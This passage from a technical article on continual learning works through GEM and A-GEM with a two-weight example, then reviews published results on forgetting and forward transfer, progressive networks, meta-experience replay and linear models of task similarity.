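Its derivative with respect to $z$ is zero when $z = g + G^\top v$. The corrected step is thus the new gradient plus some non-negative amount of each old task's gradient. Substituting this back leaves a problem in $v$ alone:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top G G^\top v + g^\top G^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge 0$$

The published paper puts a minus sign in front of the rows of $G$, which contradicts the paper's constraint. With that sign, the example below would give $v = 0$ and no correction.

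### An example with two weights, and A-GEM's shortcut

Suppose a network has only two weights and has learned two tasks. The gradient on the new task is $g = (2, -1)$, and the memory gradients are $g_1 = (0, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. The inner products of $g$ with them are −1 and −3, so an ordinary step would raise the loss on both old tasks. The dual problem is to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2\right) - v_1 - 3v_2$$

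If negative multipliers were allowed, the minimum would be at $v = (-1, 2)$, and the step would be zero. Since they are not, the solution is $v = (0, 1.5)$, and the step is

$$z = (2, -1) + 1.5 \times (-1, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

This step leaves the loss of the second old task unchanged and lowers the loss of the first. Correcting for the second task had already removed the conflict with the first, so GEM did not have to add any of the first task's gradient.

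Chaudhry and colleagues introduced a cheaper version in 2018, averaged GEM or A-GEM. It replaces the separate constraints with a single one, that the average loss over all the memories must not rise. At each step A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes one gradient on it, $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ have a negative inner product, A-GEM subtracts the part of $g$ that points against $g_{\text{ref}}$:

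$$z = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

The formula comes from the same derivation, but with one multiplier instead of many, so the dual can be solved explicitly, without quadratic programming.

In the example, a batch that represents both old tasks equally gives $g_{\text{ref}} = (-0.5, 1)$. Then $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} = -2$ and $g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}} = 1.25$, so

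$$z = (2, -1) + 1.6 \times (-0.5, 1) = (1.2,\ 0.6)$$

The table gives the first-order change in each loss, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Method | Step | New task | First old task | Second old task | Average of old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (2, −1) | −5 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| GEM | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A-GEM | (1.2, 0.6) | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

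A-GEM keeps the average of the old losses constant, but lets the second task get worse while the first improves. Chaudhry and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. On Split CIFAR-100, the largest drop in accuracy on any one task's stored examples was 5 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images, the largest drops were 14 and 15 points, so GEM's stricter protection hardly extended beyond the stored examples to other images from the same tasks.

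Both methods slow down learning of the new task. In this example, its loss falls by 5 times the learning rate without protection, by 1.8 times with A-GEM and by only 0.5 times with GEM. More generally, when either method projects a gradient, the first-order improvement on the new task equals $\alpha \lVert z \rVert^2$, where $z$ is the projected gradient, and the projection never makes the gradient longer. From a given set of weights, the constraint can therefore only reduce immediate progress on the new task or leave it unchanged. If a GEM network learns a new task faster than an unprotected one at the same learning rate, the reason must be the weights it brings to that task, which may, for example, encode useful features that the unprotected network has overwritten.

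### Forward transfer in the GEM experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, each with 20 tasks. The network saw every example once, in mini-batches of ten, so a digit task with 1,000 examples lasted 100 steps and a CIFAR-100 task with 2,500 examples lasted 250. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units for the digits, and a reduced version of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, for CIFAR-100.

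"Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning" compared GEM with five alternatives. The simplest trained one network on the tasks in sequence, in the ordinary way. Another gave every task its own network, with a twentieth as many hidden units. A third, used only for the digits, shared the upper layers of one network but gave every task its own input layer. The other two were elastic weight consolidation and iCaRL, a method that stores examples and classifies a new image by its similarity to them.

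GEM had the highest final accuracy on all three sequences, averaging 83% on permuted digits, 86% on rotated digits and 68% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training reached 60%, 53% and 46%. GEM's backward transfer was slightly positive on each sequence, between 0.004 and 0.025, so accuracy on earlier tasks did not fall on average as later ones were learned.

The results for zero-shot forward transfer were very different. The figures come from the paper's appendix, where a value of 0.01 means accuracy one percentage point above an untrained network's.

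| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 0.0093 | 0.4254 | −0.0006 |
| Separate network for each task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate input layer for each task | 0.0059 | 0.0177 | not tested |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.0054 | 0.5524 | −0.0077 |
| iCaRL | not tested | not tested | 0 |
| GEM | 0.0088 | 0.6647 | −0.0078 |

The printed forward transfer scores are slightly too low. The paper's definition divides by 19, the number of tasks that have a predecessor, but the matrix for ordinary training on rotated digits gives the printed 0.4254 only if the sum is divided by 20. Dividing by 19 gives 0.448. The same 5% correction would raise GEM's score to about 0.70 and does not change the comparison between methods.

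Only the rotated digits show substantial forward transfer. In the full accuracy matrix, the GEM network trained on just the first task recognised 72% of the digits at that task's angle, 64% at the second task's angle, 53% at the third and 45% at the fourth. By the tenth, it was close to chance. This steady decline implies that the tasks came in order of angle, about nine degrees apart. The high transfer score therefore depends much more on the spacing and order of the tasks than on any general ability to learn new ones.

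In permuted digits, each task rearranges the pixels, so a first-layer weight that received a pixel from the middle of the image can receive one from anywhere in the next task. The trained network's answers on the new arrangement are therefore essentially arbitrary. All the forward transfer scores are below 0.01. They are indistinguishable from zero, because the untrained network's accuracy ranged from 5% to 14% across the permuted tasks, a much wider variation.

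The scores on CIFAR-100 are near zero because each new task starts with a random final layer. The network with a separate input layer per task shows that a random first layer has the same effect. It scored only 0.018 on rotated digits, although its upper layers had trained on all the earlier angles and GEM scored 0.66 on the same tasks. Zero-shot transfer in these experiments required a trained path from the pixels to the labels, and only a fully shared network on rotated digits had one. The results are consistent with the views of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who expected little from task numbers alone and left richer task descriptions to later work.

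On rotated digits, GEM scored 0.66 for forward transfer and ordinary training scored 0.43, but their different learning rates make it hard to attribute the gap to GEM's memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned the learning rate separately for each method and chose 0.003 for ordinary training, 0.01 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.1 for GEM, which is also the order of the forward transfer scores. During the first task, GEM has no past tasks to protect, so it is identical to ordinary training apart from the learning rate. Yet after that task the GEM network was at 72% accuracy and the ordinary one at 28%, a difference that memory cannot have caused directly. Memory may have helped indirectly, because a network protected from forgetting can use a higher learning rate and so learn more from 100 mini-batches.

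### Gains that the zero-shot score missed

The same appendix contains evidence of a kind of forward transfer that the score does not measure. With ordinary training on Split CIFAR-100, accuracy on each task right after training on it averaged 41% for the first five tasks and 69% for the last five. The later tasks do not seem to have been easier, because the separate small networks averaged 42% on the first five and 41% on the last five. The shared network apparently became much better at learning new classes, even though its forward transfer score was −0.0006.

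The small networks also benefited from earlier tasks, although their forward transfer is zero by construction because each one stays untrained until its task arrives. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato selected, each new network began as a copy of the previous one. On permuted digits, accuracy just after training was 18% for the first network and 57% for the last. All permuted tasks are equally hard, so 18% is a fair estimate of what a fresh network would achieve on any of them, and the earlier tasks roughly tripled the last network's accuracy.

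These networks were very small, with five units in each hidden layer, and 100 steps were far too few to train one from random weights. Part of the gain may come from starting with weights that earlier training, on any task, had brought to a useful size. The ordinary network, with 100 units per layer, reached 78% on the first permuted task and stayed around 80% on the later ones, so it gained little. The published matrices also come from only one run per method. Even so, they show that learning can improve greatly even when the score in the table is zero.

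### A-GEM: lower cost, similar learning speed

GEM needs a lot of computation because it calculates a gradient for every past task at every step. Chaudhry and colleagues also found that as tasks accumulate, the new gradient conflicts with at least one old task's gradient at almost every step, so GEM has to solve its quadratic program nearly every time. A-GEM checks for conflict with a single average gradient instead, and the share of steps with a conflict levelled off much lower.

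GEM has to store one gradient per task, each as large as the network, whereas A-GEM stores one for the new task and one for the memory. With 20 tasks, A-GEM needs about a tenth of the storage for gradients. In timings by Chaudhry and colleagues, A-GEM trained about 7 times faster than GEM on Permuted MNIST (477 seconds against 3,442) and about 12 times faster on Split CIFAR-100 (449 seconds against 5,238), although they describe it as about 100 times faster. Ordinary training took 186 seconds on Permuted MNIST and 105 on Split CIFAR-100.

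Chaudhry and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate on the first three tasks, then started again and made a single pass over the other 17, reporting results only for those 17. Earlier researchers usually tuned these settings by running through the whole task sequence many times, which a learner that sees each example only once could not do.

They measured learning speed by the learning curve area over the first ten mini-batches, or 100 examples. The table also includes progressive networks and RWalk. Progressive networks add new layers for each task and connect them to the old ones, so they cannot forget. RWalk, like elastic weight consolidation, restrains changes to important weights. Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy.

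| Method | Permuted MNIST: final accuracy | Forgetting | Learning curve area | Split CIFAR-100: final accuracy | Forgetting | Learning curve area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 47.9% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 42.9% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.3% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 42.4% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| RWalk | 85.7% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 40.9% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Progressive networks | 93.5% | 0 | 0.19 | 59.2% | 0 | 0.21 |
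| GEM | 89.5% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 61.2% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 0.06 | 0.29 | 62.3% | 0.07 | 0.35 |

A-GEM matched GEM's accuracy with a fraction of the computation. The methods differed much less in learning curve area than in forgetting. On permuted digits, ordinary training lost 51 points per task and had an area of 0.26, while A-GEM lost 6 points and had an area of 0.29. GEM forgot as little as A-GEM but learned new permuted tasks more slowly than the ordinary network, as one would expect if its many constraints shorten the steps. On CIFAR-100, however, GEM had the largest area of all. Progressive networks forgot nothing but learned most slowly on both sequences, because a large part of the network is new and random at the start of every task.

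Even the small differences between the other methods may have little to do with memory. Methods with higher learning rates tended to learn faster early on, as in the GEM experiments. On permuted digits, ordinary training and elastic weight consolidation used a learning rate of 0.03 and had areas of 0.26 and 0.27, while RWalk and A-GEM used 0.1 and had areas of 0.31 and 0.29. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training used a rate of 0.01 and the other three used 0.03.

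Chaudhry and colleagues concluded that the small differences suggest a "poor ability of current methods to transfer knowledge", even after a method has eliminated forgetting. The results support the narrower claim that large reductions in forgetting brought little or no increase in learning speed. It is harder to tell whether transfer was poor in absolute terms, because the methods would also have similar learning-curve areas if they all transferred a great deal, and the experiments include no fresh network trained on each task for comparison.

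### Telling the network what the new task is

Chaudhry and colleagues found that every method learned much faster when they gave the network a description of each new task. They used two collections of photographs that list attributes, such as feather colour, for every class. Split CUB divides 200 bird species into 20 tasks of ten, with 300 training images per task. Split AWA has 20 tasks of five animal classes each, drawn from a pool of 50.

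Instead of giving a new class random weights in the final layer, the joint embedding model computes them from the class's attributes. It learns one vector for each attribute, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$. If $a_c$ is the list of attribute values for class $c$, and $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the network extracts from image $x$, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = \phi(x) \cdot (a_c W)$$

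The network then converts the scores of all the classes in the task into probabilities. The product $a_c W$ adds up the vectors of the attributes that the class has. For a bird with yellow feathers and a red beak, this means adding two vectors that the network may have learned from other species, so the new species has meaningful weights before the network has seen any pictures of it. Split CIFAR-100 lacked this trained path to the labels.

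The model can be combined with any of the training methods, and it sped up learning considerably. With ordinary sequential training, the learning curve area rose from 0.29 to 0.52 on the birds and from 0.21 to 0.37 on the animals. With A-GEM, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 on the birds and from 0.29 to 0.39 on the animals. The choice of training method again mattered little compared with these increases. Final accuracy also improved, from 62% to 71% for A-GEM on the birds.

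When the network had descriptions, zero-shot accuracy rose over the sequence, which Chaudhry and colleagues took as a sign that the models were getting better at forward transfer. The bird sequence supports that reading more clearly than the animal one, because no species appears in two bird tasks, while the animal tasks draw repeatedly from the same 50 classes. After ten tasks, about two thirds of the animals in a new task would already have appeared in an earlier one, so some of the improvement there is probably recognition of familiar animals. The bird networks, however, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so their features did not come from the earlier bird tasks alone.

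Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) repeated these experiments in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* and reported the zero-shot forward transfer scores, given here in percentage points.

| Method | Birds, no descriptions | Birds, with descriptions | Animals, no descriptions | Animals, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 0.4 | 32.5 | −0.6 | 11.7 |
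| A-GEM | 0.1 | 34.9 | 0.3 | 15.2 |

With descriptions, a network's accuracy on ten bird species it had never seen was more than 30 points higher than an untrained network's. Nearly all of this gain came from the descriptions, since ordinary training with no memory of past tasks scored almost as well as A-GEM. A-GEM's lead of 2.4 points on the birds is smaller than the uncertainty Hu and colleagues give for either score. On the animals its lead is 3.5 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.6 for each score, so memory may have helped a little there. Descriptions like these are available only for unusually well-annotated datasets, and they help only if new classes share attributes with old ones.

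### What later variants changed

GEM and A-GEM are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use A-GEM as a baseline, including in few-shot comparisons from 2026. Later variants mostly adjusted the balance between preserving performance on old tasks and learning the new one.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, pointed out that both methods always use the full new gradient and add some amount of the memory gradient to it. A-GEM adds none when the two do not conflict. The amount does not depend on how well the network is doing on either the old tasks or the new one. In their simpler scheme, MEGA-I, the step is

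$$z = g + \frac{\ell_{\text{ref}}}{\ell_{\text{new}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ are the current losses on the memory and on the new data. Once the new loss falls below a threshold, the network trains on the memory alone. This gives up A-GEM's guarantee in exchange for flexibility. In the two-weight example, equal losses would give a step of (1.5, 0), which lowers the new task's loss by 3 times the learning rate but raises the average old loss by 0.75 times. A second scheme, MEGA-II, uses the losses to decide how far to rotate the new gradient towards the memory gradient. It reached 66.1% on Split CIFAR-100, which Guo and colleagues put about 5% above the previous best method.

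Hu and colleagues instead strengthened the protection of old tasks. When the new gradient conflicts with the memory gradient, their method scales both to length 1 and requires the step to have an inner product of at least $\epsilon$ with the memory gradient, so that the old losses fall rather than stay level. Final accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 rose from 58.6% with A-GEM to 63.9%, and the best value of $\epsilon$ was 0.5. This requirement can prevent any progress on the new task. In the two-weight example, the first-order improvement on the new task disappears at $\epsilon = 0.45$, and at 0.5 the step makes performance on the new task slightly worse.

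GEM itself has a setting with a similar purpose, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato mention only briefly. They add a small constant, 0.5 in all three experiments, to the multipliers $v$, which pushes the step further towards the old tasks' gradients. In *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied this "memory strength", describing it as a lower limit on the multipliers, and found that it improved average accuracy by 1.85 points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated ones. They argue that a step can satisfy the constraint on the stored examples and still raise the loss on the rest of the old task's data, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' figures for the worst-affected task. A stricter constraint leaves a margin for this error. Their own method, modular GEM, creates this margin by splitting each constraint into several, one for each part of the network or of a task's memory.

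Liu and colleagues use "forward transfer" in yet another sense, to mean the inner product of the new task's gradient with the step. This is the first-order progress on the new task, so in the two-weight example it would be 5 without protection, 1.8 with A-GEM and 0.5 with GEM. It measures how much the constraints limit new learning, and a network that had never seen an earlier task would have no such constraints.

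## Where the gain comes from and when it appears

In the GEM experiments, a network trained on Split CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way became much better at learning new classes, although its zero-shot score stayed at zero. The earlier tasks must have left something useful behind, which could be weights that make a good starting point, features that suit the new task, frozen units that new ones can use, gradients that align across tasks, or stored data. A model small enough to solve by hand shows what a starting point can do on its own.

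### A model with one measure of similarity

Suppose that each task has a single best setting of the weights, $w^*$, and that the loss is half the squared distance from it:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2$$

The gradient is $w - w^*$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $1-\alpha$. If the squared distance at the start is $D$, the loss after $n$ steps is

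$$L_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^{2n} D$$

Let every task's solution be a vector of length 1, and let $r$ be the cosine similarity between the old solution and the new one. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A fresh network starts from zero, so $D = 1$. A network that has fully learned the old task starts from the old solution $u$, so

$$D = \lVert u - w^* \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2r = 2 - 2r$$

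Starting from the old solution is better only if $2 - 2r < 1$, which means $r > \frac{1}{2}$. The table gives the loss for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps on the new task | Fresh network | From the old solution, r = 0.8 | Gain at r = 0.8 | From the old solution, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2000 | 0.3000 | 0.7000 |
| 5 | 0.1743 | 0.0697 | 0.1046 | 0.2441 |
| 10 | 0.0608 | 0.0243 | 0.0365 | 0.0851 |
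| 20 | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.0044 | 0.0103 |

An old solution with similarity $r = 0.3$ to the new one is a worse start than zero because most of it lies in other directions and has to be unlearned. An unrelated old solution ($r = 0$) doubles the initial loss compared with starting from zero. Shrinking the old solution before training would help. Multiplying it by $c$ makes its squared distance from the new solution $1 - 2cr + c^2$, which is smallest at $c = r$, where it equals $1 - r^2$. With that scaling, the old solution is a better start than zero for any positive $r$.

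The gain in loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^{2n}(2r-1)$, which here shrinks by 19% with every step. The lead in training steps, however, stays constant. At $r = 0.8$, the network is always about 4.3 steps ahead of the fresh one. Comparing final losses would therefore show almost no transfer, while counting the steps needed to reach a given loss would show the whole lead.

The factor $1-\alpha$ is the same for every task, so a network starting from the same distance learns its thousandth task as fast as its first. The model therefore has transfer but no loss of plasticity, and real networks lose plasticity because they differ from the model. The gain also cannot build up over tasks if training reaches each solution, because only the latest task then affects where the next one starts. The gain can grow only if training stops before reaching each solution, which leaves a blend of several old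 solutions, or if something outside the model contributes, such as features that many tasks share.

### Features, starting weights and frozen columns

An old task can leave useful features in a deep network even if the final layer restarts from random weights. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of linear probes on the network's frozen features just before it trained on each new task. On a sequence of clothing images, the probes were 11 to 13 percentage points more accurate than probes on a randomly initialised network. On handwritten digits, the difference ranged from −5.7 to +1.5 points. The paper attributes the gain on clothing to edges, contours and silhouettes that many garments share, although a probe's accuracy doesn't show which features it relies on.

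Good probe results do not mean that a network should keep its old features fixed. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained agents on altered versions of the video game Pong, on Atari games and on 3D mazes. They compared several ways of using a network that had already learned another game, including their own, the progressive network. It gives each task a new column, a complete network with random initial weights, and freezes all the old columns. The new column receives the old columns' features as extra inputs:

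$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} U_{k,m,i}\, h_{m,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ holds the column's own weights, $U$ holds the connections from older columns, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. In practice a small trainable network replaces each $U$. Training on the new task can change $W$ and $U$ but not the old columns, so the network does not forget earlier tasks.

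The table gives the area under the learning curve as a percentage of a fresh network's. The figures are means over pairs of games, with medians in brackets. Each result averages the best 3 of 25 runs.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Trained on another game, only the output layer retrained | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
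| Trained on another game, all layers retrained | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| New column beside a frozen random one | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

With fixed features, agents usually failed to learn even a variant of Pong that differed only in its colours, noise, size or orientation, but the same weights were a good starting point when all the layers could change. Progressive networks had about the same median score as this ordinary retraining. Their mean on the mazes was much higher because of very large gains on a few games. The random column, a control that had learned nothing, also raised the score on the Pong variants and mazes, so some of the benefit there must come from the extra units and connections rather than from earlier learning.

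On Atari, where the random column did not help, progressive networks learned 8 of 12 new games better than a fresh network and 2 worse. Retraining all layers helped in only 5. Rusu and colleagues then measured how strongly the agents' choices depended on each column. Networks that relied entirely on old visual features did worst, and those that added new features to the old ones did best. The researchers suggest that old features can lead quickly to a poor solution, or that a passable strategy leaves the agent with too little reason to explore. Neither can happen in the quadratic model, which has only one minimum.

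Progressive networks had the slowest early learning in Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison. But that comparison covered only the first ten mini-batches, when a new column is still nearly random, whereas the game experiments ran for up to 40 million steps. Size is a lasting drawback, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. The network also needs a task label to choose a column.

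### Reusing units in a network of fixed size

Recyclable unit gating freezes old units in the same way but keeps the network's size fixed. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe, 2026) develops the method for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back to themselves at every time step. All free units take part when a new task begins. Each has a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its connections, and a penalty closes the gate unless the unit improves the fit enough. After training, the method freezes the units whose gates exceed 0.5 and gives the rest new random weights for the next task. Frozen units can send signals to new units but cannot receive signals from them, so learning a new task doesn't disrupt what the network learned on earlier ones.

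Hashemi and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the long-term behaviour of several systems of equations, some of them chaotic. To measure transfer, they compared networks with and without connections from old units to new ones, using 40 settings and ten runs of each. The connections brought no clear advantage on four dissimilar systems, but they gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of units used on four versions of the Lorenz equations that differed in one parameter. On the Lorenz tasks, connections from old units were also stronger relative to those among a task's own units.

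This is a gain in accuracy and capacity, and the experiment did not test whether the network learned faster. Hashemi and colleagues say they do not know what the new units take from the old ones. Recycling also only delays when the network runs out of free units, because it never releases a frozen one.

*Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) makes the reusable parts explicit. Its tasks consist of stages, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering its direction, and responding in the same or the opposite direction. One system infers the current stage, and a recurrent network has a separate set of weights for each stage. When a new task contains a familiar stage, the network reuses that stage's weights.

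The network learned nearly every task faster after learning another one first. The exceptions were memory tasks that followed tasks with few stages in common. Here too, loss fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly above that of a network trained from scratch. The largest gain came when a new task needed only familiar stages in a new order. Shan and colleagues froze the recurrent network and let only the other system learn, and accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials. Three alternative methods reached 53% to 64% after 512 trials of training the full model. Transfer can be strong when the network divides its knowledge into the same parts as the tasks, but these tasks were designed to share stages.

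### Gradients that agree

GEM corrects a training step when the gradients of two tasks conflict. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, try to change the weights so that conflicts become rarer. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients on two examples. They call a positive inner product transfer, because a small step on one example then also lowers the loss on the other, and a negative one interference. They would therefore like to minimise

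$$L_i + L_j - \lambda\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement. Doing this directly requires expensive second derivatives, but a sequence of ordinary steps contains the same term. Suppose the network takes a step on example 1 and then one on example 2. By the second step the weights have moved by $-\alpha g_1$, so the gradient on example 2 is about $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The total movement is

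$$-\alpha\,(g_1 + g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1)$$

The gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is $H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1$. The extra term, averaged over both orders of the examples, is therefore half that gradient, and it moves the weights towards greater agreement between $g_1$ and $g_2$.

Riemer and colleagues' method, meta-experience replay, mixes each new example with random examples from a memory and updates the weights on them one at a time. It then keeps only a fraction of the total change to the weights. This allows many large steps in a row with little net change, which gives the agreement term more influence. The random memory examples are necessary because the argument depends on the examples coming in random order.

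Meta-experience replay reduced the conflict between gradients on new and past examples. On permuted digits, their average inner product was −0.57 with ordinary replay and +0.04 with meta-experience replay. On rotated digits, it rose from −1.65 to +0.02. These numbers measure agreement with tasks the network has already seen, and a gain on future tasks depends on whether that agreement extends to them.

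The evidence for that is mixed. Meta-experience replay averaged 86.4% accuracy right after training on each permuted task, compared with 80.5% for GEM and 69.2% for ordinary training. However, it used each new example in ten batches there, so some of the lead may come from extra training. On rotated digits, it led GEM by only 1.2 points after training and 0.8 points in zero-shot forward transfer, and the 0.8-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

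*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to models with 99 million to 6 billion weights, trained on English, French and German in turn with 100 billion tokens each. Every 500 steps, the method keeps only a tenth of the change in the weights over those steps. This improved the loss on each language right after training on it, with almost no extra computation. Replay improved it too, but required a third more computation when old text made up a quarter of each batch. Both methods therefore help a model learn a sequence of languages. But the experiments included no fresh models trained on French or German alone, so they do not show how much of that learning came from the earlier languages.

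### Similar inputs and similar outputs

The quadratic model describes the relation between two tasks with one number. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, splits it into two, because tasks can have similar inputs but different correct outputs, or the reverse. In his linear model, a few hidden variables $s$ generate both the input and the correct output:

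$$x = A s \qquad y = B s$$

The correlation between two tasks' $A$ matrices, $\rho_a$, measures how similar their input features are. The correlation between their $B$ matrices, $\rho_b$, measures how similar their outputs are. Suppose a network has fully learned the first task and has not yet trained on the second. Taking an untrained network's error on the second task as 1, the first task lowers the error by

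$$\rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a)$$

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the inputs are identical, the formula becomes $2\rho_b - 1$, with the same threshold of one half as in the quadratic model. When the new inputs are unlike the old ones, the old weights produce little output, so they neither help nor harm. When the inputs are similar, the network produces strong outputs based on the old task. If those are wrong for the new task, the error is larger than if the network had produced no output. Similar inputs therefore cause interference when they are much more alike than the outputs. For a given output similarity, the gain is greatest when $\rho_a = \rho_b$, and any further increase in input similarity reduces it.

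This fits the standard test sequences. Permuted digits combine unfamiliar inputs with the same ten outputs, and zero-shot transfer on them is close to zero. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so the input is familiar but the output learned for it earlier is now wrong. In Hiratani's simulations with permuted digits, changing the relation between the hidden variables and the outputs made transfer negative.

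The formula also explains why keeping tasks apart can reduce transfer. One common protection against forgetting switches off a random part of the network for each task. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs stays on, the effective input similarity falls from $\rho_a$ to $q\rho_a$. This increases transfer when the inputs are more alike than the outputs, for the same reason that shrinking the old solution helps in the quadratic model, but reduces it otherwise. If all combinations of input and output similarity between 0 and 1 are equally likely, transfer is highest when three quarters of the inputs stay on, with an average gain of 0.19 compared with 0.17 when everything is on. Forgetting keeps falling as more of the network is switched off.

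Transfer between two tasks often depends on which is learned first, although Hiratani's correlations are the same in both directions. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures transfer by training an agent on one task and then retraining it on another, for every pair in a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks. Most pairs showed negative transfer. Three of the tasks were good preparation for many others, but agents did worse on those three after training on practically any other task. Rusu and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in Pong. All the visual features learned on a noisy version carried over to the clean one, but a network trained first on the clean version had to relearn some of its features for the noisy one.

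### Headroom and a gain from replayed data

Hiratani's formula applies before any training on the new task. With unlimited data, his network eventually learns that task perfectly from any starting point, so earlier learning no longer helps or harms it. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for transfer. The first rules out this case by requiring that the new task have headroom, meaning improvement that training on its own limited data does not achieve. The other two are that whatever carries the gain must persist throughout training and must come from a compatible source task.

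They tested the conditions on a language model with half a billion weights and eight tasks, ranging from judging a writer's stance to summarising text, completing code and doing arithmetic. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the pretrained model. For each target task they started a new adapter and compared three kinds of training of equal length:

- $N$ examples of the target task alone
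- ten times as many target examples
- the same $N$ target examples in an equal mixture with data from one source task

If $S_t(N)$ is the final accuracy on task $t$ after training on $N$ of its own examples, headroom is

$$\text{headroom}_t(N) = S_t(N_{\max}) - S_t(N)$$

with $N_{\max} = 500$. On one of the arithmetic tasks, accuracy was 0.397 with 10 examples and 0.588 with 500, so the headroom at 10 examples was 0.191. Mixing in data from a well-chosen source raised accuracy by 0.066, or about a third of the headroom. The model did as well with 10 target examples and the source data as it would have done with about 20 target examples alone.

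The gain shrank as the number of target examples grew, but it never became negative on this task, which Meng and colleagues chose because transfer to it was strong. Across all five classification tasks, the gains were typically smaller and became negative once no headroom remained. At that point, training on source data only took up time that could have been spent training on the target's own data.

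Part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting, regardless of what the source contains. In 500 steps with batches of four, a model with only 10 examples sees each one 200 times and is likely to overfit. Mixing in any other data in equal proportion cuts this to 100. Replay drawn evenly from all the other tasks does the same, but it captured less than half the gain, so more than half depends on choosing a good source.

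The evidence for the second condition, a carrier that persists, is weaker. Starting the new adapter from the source task's trained adapter gave an early lead, but further training erased it, and there was no final gain for any number of examples. Meng and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulled the weights towards the source adapter at every step. Over five pairs of tasks, average accuracy was 44.7% with target data alone, 45.3% with the penalty and 45.5% with mixed data. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy to 44.1%. They conclude that the more the carrier persists, the larger the gain, but with the better penalty setting the three averages differ by less than one percentage point. Their standard errors in a related measurement were between 0.2 and 1.0 points.

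On a different set of 15 tasks, the best of 14 ways of reusing old parameters improved accuracy by half a point, but on average the 14 lowered it by 0.8 points. However, ten times as much target data improved accuracy on these tasks by only 2 points, so no method of transfer could have shown much of a gain.

The weak result for old weights applies to final accuracy after many passes over a few examples, where the quadratic model also predicts almost no gain. Rusu and colleagues found large gains from old weights when they measured performance over the whole learning curve. The advantage can also last to the end of training. In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiments, a model that started with English weights finished its Danish training with a lower loss than a network trained from scratch, without deliberate replay. Whether the gain lasts therefore matters most when training continues until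 the model can learn little more from the new data.

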